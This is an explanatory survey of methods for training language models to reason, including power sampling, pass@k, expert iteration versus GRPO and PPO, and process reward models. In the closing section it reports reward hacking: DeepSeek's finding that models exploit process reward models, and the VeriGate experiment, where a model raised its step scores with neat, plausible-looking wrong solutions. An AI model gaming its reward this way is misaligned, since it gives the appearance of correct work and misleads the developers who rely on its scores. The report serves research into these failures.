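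The usual shortcut for sampling from the power distribution is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately. The result differs because this doesn't account for how the rest of the answer might go. Suppose a model can give one answer that starts with *a*, with probability 40%, and three that start with *b*, with probability 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution chooses *a* with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. Low-temperature sampling squares only the first letters' probabilities, 40% and 60%, and chooses *a* with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%.

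Computing the power distribution exactly would require going through every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from distributions that are hard to compute.

1. The model adds a block of 192 tokens to its answer.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
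3. The algorithm keeps the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance that step 2 turns $x$ into $x'$.

4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then returns to step 1 for the next block.

The procedure needs no verifier, because it uses the model's own probabilities to choose which version to keep. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They trained the GRPO models on MATH only.

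| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
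| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH, power sampling recovers 87% of RL's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, recovers 67% and 54%. GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, so the share recovered for that model would mean little.

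The HumanEval results are weaker evidence because they compare power sampling with models whose RL training used only mathematics, so they don't show how power sampling would compare with RL on programming. GRPO even lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score. The two Qwen models also have identical base scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Power sampling generates about $N T/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $N$ is the number of rewrites per block, $T$ the length of the answer and $B$ the block size. With 10 rewrites, blocks of 192 tokens and an average answer of 679 tokens, the factor is 8.84. Karan and Du compare this to the sampling in one pass of GRPO over the same number of problems, with eight attempts at each. The training is done only once, while power sampling generates the extra tokens for every question. The factor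 grows with the length of the answer and would be about 130 for 10,000 tokens.

### Larger models, other tasks and longer training

The base model doesn't always catch up with its RL version. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two GURU models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and data tables. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up at k = 64, but the 32-billion-parameter one never did. Size alone can't explain the difference, because some 32-billion-parameter base models overtook their RL versions in Yue and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different training problems and sampling settings.

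The effect of RL also depends on the type of task. On logic puzzles that ask which person lives in which house, both GURU models solved problems that their base models didn't solve in the attempts allowed. In a separate experiment, scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after RL on other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly rose. Cheng and colleagues infer that RL brings out existing knowledge in subjects that pretraining covers well and is more likely to teach new skills in other subjects.

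*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL version of a 7-billion-parameter model also stayed ahead of its base model on questions about gene editing as k grew, while the pass@k curves of the 1.5-billion-parameter models crossed. But these questions are multiple choice. With five options, random guessing gets at least one right answer in 20 attempts 99% of the time, so pass@k is a poor measure of knowledge at large k.

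RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@k. Cheng and colleagues found that raising the temperature, or letting the model choose among more of its probable tokens, recovered some of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised their RL models' temperature until the outputs were as varied as the base model's. The RL models improved slightly but still scored below the base model, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

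Another possibility is that RL needs longer training. *BroRL* (2025) cites ProRL as evidence that prolonged RL can expand what a model can solve, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes ProRL's gains as continuing over thousands of training steps. Cheng and colleagues add that the claimed new strategies appeared mainly in areas where the base model was weak. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reconciles the two sides by dividing training into two stages. Early training concentrates on known solutions and may narrow what the model can solve, while longer training finds new solutions. The 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment would fall in the early stage.

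Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) independently tested the ProRL model in *MATH-Beyond*. They searched 53,682 high-school competition problems for ones that a stronger model could answer but smaller models could not, then ran 11 base models and 10 further-trained ones 1,024 times on each remaining problem. At least one of the 21 models never solved 181 of these problems, and none of the base models ever solved 41. ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model did poorly even at pass@1024.

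That result weakens the claim for mathematics but doesn't settle it for other subjects. The 181-problem set is also somewhat biased against the RL models, because their failures helped determine which problems it includes.

### Why pass@k overstates what a model can do

Pass@k assumes an oracle that can recognize the right answer. During testing, the stored answer serves as the oracle, but a new mathematics problem has no stored answer. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study a model's limits, not its practical usefulness.

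The difference is large on hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@256 is 92%. On average, 256 attempts include 2.6 correct answers and 253.4 wrong ones. The verifier with a 10% error rate accepts about 2.3 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted answer is right only about 8% of the time. If RL raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 20%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, but a randomly chosen accepted answer is now right 69% of the time. RL can therefore make a model much more useful while barely changing its pass@256.

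Pass@k is closer to usable ability in programming tasks that come with thorough tests. For mathematics, a process reward model can choose among the answers, but it also makes mistakes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven ways that even simple answer checkers can fail, such as marking "5, 3, 4" wrong because the stored answer reads "3, 4, 5". These errors can make pass@k too low. Computation also limits sampling, especially for agents, because a single attempt may take dozens of turns and few users can run 256 attempts.

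## Training on the model's own filtered successes

Picking the best of many attempts requires a reliable verifier for every new question. Verifiers are easier to get during training, because developers already know the answers to the training problems. Filtered fine-tuning therefore selects successful attempts during training, so that the model succeeds more often on its first try.

### How expert iteration works

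Game-playing programs were trained in repeated rounds of this kind before language models were. In expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues described in 2017, a network proposes moves, a slower look-ahead search finds better ones, and the network learns to copy the search. For a language model, a verifier usually takes the place of the search, so the model learns from its own answers with the wrong ones removed.

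Chaudhry traces the language-model versions of this method to a few projects. STaR (2022) repeatedly trains a model on its own explanations that lead to correct answers. RFT (2023) samples solutions from fine-tuned models and adds the correct ones to the training data. ReST-EM (2024) samples outputs, filters them with a right-or-wrong signal, fine-tunes on those that pass, and repeats the cycle a few times.

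Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran expert iteration as follows.

1. The current model writes 96 answers to each training question.
2. A program removes wrong answers and duplicates.
3. The remaining answers join those from earlier rounds.
4. A fresh copy of the original pretrained model trains on the whole set with the ordinary SFT loss.
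5. The new model goes back to step 1, until accuracy on a validation set stops rising.

Havrilla and colleagues found the restart in step 4 crucial for the best results. Chaudhry instead kept training the model from the previous round.

If the new model fitted the kept answers perfectly, its probabilities on a training problem $x$ would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

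where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p(x)$ is the old model's chance of solving the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of attempts, by trial and error in 10%, and fails in the other 70%. After a perfect fit, it would use algebra 67% of the time and trial and error 33%. The filter removes the failures but leaves the balance between the two successful methods unchanged.

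A model that fit the filtered answers perfectly would therefore, after one round, solve every training problem that had at least one correct answer. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, and developers care about problems outside the training set. Later rounds help if the improved model finds answers to problems it couldn't solve before, or better answers to the others.

### What GRPO does differently

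GRPO lowers the probability of failed attempts, while filtered fine-tuning discards them. Raising the probability of correct answers lowers the probability of everything else, because probabilities sum to one, but it doesn't single out the mistakes the model makes. Chaudhry describes a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that separated the two effects. Penalizing only wrong attempts often matched GRPO, while reinforcing only correct attempts raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered pass@k at larger k.

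The two methods also divide their training differently between easy and hard problems. Filtered fine-tuning with 192 attempts per problem keeps about 182 for a problem that the model solves 95% of the time and 10 for one that it solves 5% of the time, so the easy problem gets about 19 times as many examples. In GRPO, if a share $\hat p$ of a group of $G$ attempts is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1-\hat p)/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. The $G\hat p$ correct attempts together receive

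$$G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

The total upward weight is 4 for a group of eight with four correct, and 2.65 with either one or seven correct. Because the formula is symmetric, problems that the model solves 5% of the time get the same total on average as problems it solves 95% of the time.

GRPO also uses fresher data. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO sampled from the current model 300 times and expert iteration did so three times, while single-round filtered fine-tuning sampled once, before training began.

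### Two earlier comparisons with PPO

Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an outcome RL algorithm older than GRPO. PPO trains an extra part of the model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, whereas GRPO compares attempts within a group. They used versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on two sets of grade-school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. The models are long out of date, but few studies since have compared the two methods so directly. The table shows accuracy when the model always takes its most probable token.

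| Starting point and test | Model size | Start | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on written solutions, GSM8K | 7 billion | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| After SFT on written solutions, GSM8K | 13 billion | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Without SFT, GSM8K | 7 billion | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| Without SFT, GSM8K | 13 billion | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| Without SFT, SVAMP | 7 billion | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| Without SFT, SVAMP | 13 billion | 5% | 69% | 51% |

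On GSM8K without SFT, expert iteration recovered 96–97% of PPO's gain. In every other setting, it gained more than PPO. In the runs that began with SFT, it used about ten times as many attempts as PPO, but both methods took about a day because PPO needed more memory and generated attempts more slowly. When Havrilla and colleagues cut the attempts per question from 96 to 4 in the runs without SFT, expert iteration needed no more attempts than PPO on GSM8K, and its accuracy ended only a few points lower.

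Havrilla and colleagues think the methods did equally well because neither explored much. The share of problems that the models solved at least once in 96 attempts leveled off early in training, and light supervised fine-tuning could raise it nearly as high. An algorithm that learns from failures has little advantage if the model keeps producing variations on solutions it already knows. They add that copying successful attempts tends to work well in settings without random events, such as mathematics problems.

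Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that expert iteration performed much worse than PPO. They pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what data the models had been trained on. One model with 150 million parameters was trained on a synthetic set of grade-school math problems with Python solutions, which it went through eight times during pretraining. It reached 60% on GSM8K after PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Expert iteration also trailed PPO on models pretrained on a mixture of solution formats, and two rounds of it barely improved models with 1 billion parameters.

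Zhao, Meterez and colleagues suspect that the restart from the original model in every round held expert iteration back. That can't be the only reason, since Havrilla and colleagues restarted too, and found that it helped. Other differences in design probably matter as well:

- *Amount of training.* Havrilla and colleagues continued until accuracy stopped rising, which took four or five rounds for models without SFT, and kept the answers from earlier rounds. In *Echo Chamber*, each of the three rounds made two passes over the newest answers only.
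- *Formats.* Models that had read several solution formats improved most under PPO when they settled on one of them, usually within the first pass over the training problems. A filter keeps correct answers in every format, so the model moves toward a single format much more slowly. This can't explain the gap of more than 15 points above, because that model had only one format of worked solutions in its pretraining data.
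- *Strength of PPO.* Havrilla and colleagues' PPO took a 7-billion-parameter model without SFT to 32%, while SFT alone took it to 41%. They needed a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent collapse. *Echo Chamber* used a much weaker penalty, and removing it gave similar results. Expert iteration may have looked good in the earlier study partly because PPO did poorly.

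Neither group changed these things one at a time, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A controlled comparison with GRPO

Chaudhry's *Is It RL or Data?* controls the comparison more tightly. GRPO in effect concentrates on problems that the model sometimes solves. If this selection explains its advantage, filtered fine-tuning on the same problems should match GRPO. Chaudhry wrote down this prediction and the results that would refute it before any training run.

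He labeled a problem easy if the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved it at least six times in eight attempts, medium if it did so two to five times, and hard if it did so at most once. One training set had 100 easy problems, and another had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard. A third kept only the 73 problems from the second set that the base model had solved one to seven times. He ran both methods on every set with three random seeds each. He tuned the settings only for filtered fine-tuning, in 27 runs. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

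The table gives greedy accuracy on 300 test problems, 100 from each of three difficulty levels. The base model scored 67.3% overall and 29.0% on the hard problems. When given 64 attempts at each of the first 100 problems, it solved 98 of them at least once.

| Training set | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead, with 95% interval | GRPO on the hard third | Pass@64, filtered fine-tuning | Pass@64, GRPO |
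|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | 40.7% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | 58.0% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 73 selected | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) | 52.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% |

The selected set is the only one on which GRPO had more attempts than filtered fine-tuning. GRPO's lead is similar in all three rows, so the extra attempts probably explain little of it.

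Filtered fine-tuning hardly improved on the base model, so GRPO's lead over it is about as large as GRPO's gain over the base model. Most of that gain came from the hard third of the test: 85% after training on the mixed set, 76% after training on the selected set and 56% after training on the easy set. The models fine-tuned on filtered samples scored only 23.3–29.7% on these problems, no better than the base model. On the easy third, the base model scored 92% and every trained model scored between 92% and 97%.

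The way the two methods weight problems could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. The base model solved every problem in the easy training set in at least six of eight attempts, so each problem contributed a similar number of examples. GRPO still led by 8.4 points after training on this set, and it raised accuracy on the hard third by nearly 12 points without training on any hard problems.

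#### Selecting problems

Chaudhry predicted that filtered fine-tuning would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it was given the selected problems. Instead, filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the selected problems than when trained on the full mixed set. The selection removed 20 hard problems and only 7 easy ones, and the number of examples for each remaining problem still depended on how often the base model solved it. Because the same model's score can vary almost as much from one machine to another, Chaudhry concludes that selection didn't help, but not that it hurt. GRPO scored only one point lower with selection.

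Training on problems of mixed difficulty helped more than selection did. Filtered fine-tuning scored 3.7 points higher when trained on the mixed set than on the easy one, and GRPO scored 4.4 points higher. The GRPO difference did not meet the preset standard, which required a gap more than twice the spread between seeds and in the same direction on a set of harder problems. GRPO's three runs on the easy set ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, and its advantage from mixed data reversed on the harder problems.

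#### Three rounds instead of one

Expert iteration on the 73 selected problems scored 70.1%, which was 3.2 points higher than single-round filtered fine-tuning and 7.7 points lower than GRPO.

Fresher samples may not account for all 3.2 points. Expert iteration also took more optimizer steps than the single round (1,963 against 1,664) and trained on more attempts (7,828 against 6,653), and the gain is not much larger than the variation between machines. On the other hand, Chaudhry reused the settings from the single-round run without searching for better ones. His version continued from the previous round's model, so the restart that Zhao, Meterez and colleagues suspected can't have held it back.

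The other 7.7 points are the combined effect of all the remaining differences between the methods: learning from failures, comparing attempts within a group, sampling 300 times instead of three, a learning rate five times as high, and more attempts. The experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

#### Controls and pass@64

The control run with a format-only reward had lower greedy accuracy than the base model. A second control, with a random reward, did much worse, at 47.7%. The gain on the test problems therefore depended on checking the answers.

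The result was different on 500 GSM8K problems, a type the models had not trained on. The base model scored 88.0%, the filtered models 90.9–91.9% and the GRPO models 92.7–93.3%. The model trained on the format reward scored 93.2%, so GRPO's gain there could come entirely from presentation.

None of the trained models beat the base model on pass@64, although GRPO raised accuracy on a single sampled attempt by at least 27 points. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results for mathematics. But it is weak evidence about whether training adds new abilities, because the base model already solved 98 of the 100 problems, which left GRPO little room to show a difference.

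#### Limits

The results come from one family of synthetic problems and one 4-billion-parameter model. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets, and the expert iteration run, after he had seen the first test results. The three filtered runs on each set shared one batch of base-model attempts, so the spread between them doesn't include the variation from sampling those attempts. On the harder problem set, the length limit cut off about 20–55% of the GRPO models' answers, so he drew no conclusions from the scores on that set.

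His version of filtered fine-tuning may also be weaker than necessary. Limiting the number of examples per problem might have narrowed the gap, since GRPO's gain was mainly on hard problems. He says the results show only that GRPO beat this recipe with this budget, not that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general.

### How often to sample again

Two studies from 2025 found that filtered training performed much closer to GRPO, according to Chaudhry's summary. Xiong and colleagues tested RAFT, which keeps only attempts with a positive reward, and found it competitive with GRPO and PPO. They attribute GRPO's main advantage to ignoring problems on which every attempt fails. Samineni and colleagues argue that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO's objective reduces to a filtered and repeated form of SFT, and they report that this form performs about as well as GRPO. Their version learns from both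 correct and wrong attempts, so the result doesn't show that failed attempts are unnecessary.

Both groups sampled from the current model at every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry trained his filtered models for four or eight passes over one fixed set of attempts at no more than 100 problems, so his results don't contradict theirs. Taken together, the results suggest that filtered training needs fresh samples, but the number of problems also differs, and Chaudhry did not test resampling at every step.

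Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, tested how often to sample, but their aim was to shorten reasoning models' answers without losing accuracy. Their method starts from GRPO and drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the division by the group's standard deviation and the subtraction of the group's mean. The reward is 1 for a correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 otherwise. This makes the method SFT on the model's own short, correct answers, with new samples at every step.

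The models were trained on mathematics problems, and the results are averages over five mathematics tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 59.0% accuracy with 10,178 tokens per answer to 59.9% with 2,186 tokens. An RL method with the same kind of reward and GRPO's normalization reached 56.8% with 2,806 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 73.3% to 72.8% while its answers became 70% shorter.

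Zhao, Chen and colleagues then compared this schedule, which draws new samples at every step, with sampling in seven rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model generated as much data as it would normally use in 50 steps and then trained on it once. Both schedules used the same number of questions, the same filter and the equivalent of 350 steps. Answers quickly became shorter with sampling at every step, while accuracy on 500 MATH problems held steady. With seven rounds, answers became only slightly shorter and accuracy dropped substantially.

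The samples also had to match the model's own probabilities. Sampling the 1.5-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 0.3 or 0.6, which favor its more probable tokens, made its answers too short, and accuracy fell or collapsed. At temperatures above 1, training became unstable.

This is the most direct evidence here that infrequent sampling hurts filtered training. But the models could already solve the problems, and the training only had to make their shorter solutions more common. Zhao, Chen and colleagues dropped the group's mean for that reason, and say that the mean helps stabilize training when a weak model has to become a strong one. Their results don't show whether sampling at every step would let filtered fine-tuning match GRPO in raising accuracy.

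#### A theory of delayed sampling

In theory, rare sampling can even be an advantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a simple algorithm that samples new attempts once every $S$ gradient steps. With $S = 1$ it is REINFORCE, the simplest form of outcome RL. With a large $S$ and rewards of 1 and 0, it resembles expert iteration. During each stage, the model moves toward a fixed target, in which the probability of each action $a$ is proportional to its old probability times its average reward $\mu(a)$:

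$$\tilde\pi(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\mu(a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,\mu(a')}$$

An action here could be an approach to a problem, with its success rate as the average reward. Suppose a model knows three approaches, which succeed 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, and uses them in 1%, 49.5% and 49.5% of its attempts. Its overall success rate is 70.3%.

With $S = 1$, each update changes an approach's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its success rate and the overall success rate. This gives +0.003 for the best approach, +0.098 for the 90% approach and −0.100 for the worst. The 90% approach gains 33 times as much as the best one, so the best one initially falls further behind. The model can use the 90% approach almost exclusively for a long time before the best one recovers.

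If the model instead trains on one batch of attempts until it fits the target, its probabilities become 1.4%, 63.4% and 35.2%. The best approach is still rare, but each stage, including this one, multiplies its probability relative to the 90% approach by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After three stages, the success rate is 84.5%, but the model still uses the best approach in only 2.3% of attempts. That approach takes 38 stages to overtake the 90% one.

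Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the best action for any fixed $S$, if the learning rate is small enough and the number of stages keeps growing. The gap to the best reward eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of gradient steps, and $S$ affects only the length of the initial phase. The choice of $S$ matters most when the best action starts with a very small probability $x$. With $K \ge 3$ actions, sampling at every step takes at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps to get close to the best reward. A suitable $S$, on the order of $1/x$, reduces this to at most about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ steps. For three actions and $x = 1\%$, these bounds are 10,000 and about 460 steps, ignoring constant factors.

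The proofs assume an unlimited number of samples, so every batch includes even the rarest actions. Real batches miss rare successes. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the base model produced no correct answer to 5 of the 100 problems in 192 attempts each, and no schedule can train the model on a success that never occurs. The theory also models a single choice with a separate score for each action, while a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes its answers to others.

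For a model that already favors the best action, the theory predicts that different values of $S$ give nearly the same results per gradient step. Zhao, Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model already solved most of the test problems, yet the two schedules produced very different results. The theory doesn't cover the length limit, limited number of samples or shared parameters in their experiment. Wang and colleagues ran only small numerical simulations and left open which of their results hold for real language models.

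## Rewarding individual steps

Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO both score each attempt as a whole. If the final answer is right, training reinforces every line, including any mistake that didn't affect the answer. Step-level supervision scores each line separately. These scores have worked well for choosing among finished answers to mathematics problems. As rewards in RL, they have mostly helped when combined with a check of the final result, and a model trained on them alone can raise its scores without solving more problems. Step feedback can also come from comparing the model's steps with an expert's.

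### Choosing among finished answers

A PRM gives each step a probability of being correct. To rank whole solutions, the software has to combine these probabilities into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them. Other researchers take the lowest or the average, and the choice matters:

| Solution | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
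| Ten steps at 95% each | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two steps at 99% and one at 60% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The two solutions have nearly equal products, but the first has a much higher lowest score. The product also falls with every extra step, so it favors short solutions.

Two studies from before the first reasoning models compared training such a scorer on steps with training it on final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its outcome-trained scorer learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. For the step-trained scorer, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

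The model generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and Uesato and colleagues selected one by majority vote or with a scorer. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check solutions with right answers for faulty steps. The reasoning error in the table is the share of those solutions with at least one faulty step.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
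|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Expert iteration on final answers | outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on written solutions | outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on written solutions | step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then expert iteration guided by the outcome-trained scorer | same scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
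| SFT, then expert iteration guided by the step-trained scorer | same scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers gave almost the same final-answer error as copying written solutions, but its correct answers came from faulty reasoning much more often. The reasoning figures are noisy. Each comes from 200 problems, and the 19.8% for training on final answers could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether a mistake counts when only one rater sees it.

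Training the scorer on step labels rather than outcome labels made little difference. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-trained scorer's judgments agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on, which helps explain this result. The two scorers were also closely related, because the step-trained one started from the other's parameters and was trained on only 9,856 step labels.

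Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. They fine-tuned scorers from the base version of GPT-4, and people labeled 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH competition problems. When the step-trained scorer picked from many solutions to each of 500 test problems, its pick was correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome-trained scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained scorer got 72.9%, the outcome-trained scorer 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

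The two large scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on the same solutions, using their large scorer in place of human labelers. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Checking only the final answer approves solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Outcome labels from the large scorer, which catches many of these solutions, worked better than that check, but not as well as step labels, which also show where the mistake is.

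The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On short grade-school problems, a scorer can learn from final answers which steps are bad, so step labels add little, but it does this much less well on competition problems. Step labels did better even with one solution per problem, so the difficulty of the problems probably matters more than the number of labels, although no experiment varied the two separately.

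Neither study compared step feedback with outcome RL as it is done today. Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, which they call RL, and Lightman and colleagues left the model that writes the solutions unchanged.

### Step scores that need no human labels

Human step labels are expensive, so later projects tried to derive them from final answers. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) has a model complete the solution several times from each step and labels the step by whether the completions reach the right answer. This measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, so an incorrect step can be approved. If the model recovers from a certain mistake in 10% of completions, and one success is enough for approval, the mistake has a 57% chance of being approved after eight completions.

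PRIME, short for *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), avoids the extra completions. It starts with two copies of a language model and trains one of them so that the ratio between the probabilities they give to a whole solution predicts whether the answer is right. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own share, which serves as its reward:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

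Here $\pi_\phi$ is the trained copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the unchanged copy and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. A token with a probability of 40% under the trained copy and 20% under the unchanged copy gets a reward of $0.69\beta$. PRIME keeps training the scorer on new attempts while RL is running.

Scores of this kind are poor at locating mistakes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProcessBench, where a scorer has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained with Math-Shepherd's labels gets 28.9 out of 100. Two scorers from the PRIME project get 34.5 and 46.6, and the higher-scoring one used extra labels from a stronger model. Another 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, gets 56.5.

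Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, also trains on outcomes alone. Their scorer writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the final answer. GRPO training rewards only the final verdict, but the verdicts on steps improve too, because checking the steps helps the scorer judge the answer. After training on 3,200 labeled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model went from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. Training helped much less without the written reasoning. Another 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points when trained to output verdicts alone, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

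But better error-finding made the scorer only slightly better at choosing answers. Fan and colleagues had it choose among eight solutions by another model on five mathematics tests. The reasoning model scored 72.8% before TIPS training and 73.3% after, compared with 67.8% for a majority vote and 78.1% for a perfect choice.

### Step scores as a reward

Choosing among answers uses a scorer once, on solutions a model wrote without regard to the score. RL runs thousands of updates that each push the model toward whatever the scorer rates highly, so the scorer's mistakes do much more harm.

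DeepSeek-AI gave up on process reward models (PRMs) while developing DeepSeek-R1, and its report gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the PRM, which takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek-AI still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers.

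Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) give an example of such exploitation in *VeriGate*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the product of its step scores as the only reward. The step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The model had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions in which each line looked plausible but the answer was wrong. The average score was 0.51 under the PRM that supplied the reward and 0.03 under a second PRM that was not used in training.

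Step scores do have something to offer where GRPO gets no signal, which is when every attempt in a group fails. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened on 41.7% of MATH training problems before training and still on 39.3% after one pass through the data. VeriGate uses step scores only in those groups:

1. If a group contains both correct and wrong attempts, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO.
2. If all attempts fail, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same attempt.
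3. The algorithm turns all the group's sums into advantages the way GRPO does with rewards, and each step's advantage applies to all its tokens.

Suppose two failed attempts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of all later steps gives 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, with an average of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.63. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.70, +0.27 and −1.01 for the first attempt and +0.74, −0.69 and −1.01 for the second. Although both attempts failed, training reinforces their good early steps and discourages the steps where they went wrong.

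The table gives averages over the six mathematics tests that Agrawal and colleagues report.

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Final answer only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 26.6% | not reported |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 21.7% | not reported |
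| Final answer, with the product of step scores when all attempts fail | 26.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 1.6 points higher with the larger one. Agrawal and colleagues describe these improvements as about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative gains on each test. The larger model's biggest relative gain, on AIME 2024, came from solving one more problem out of 30. The smaller model's lead over the GRPO variant in the second row was only 1.2 points.

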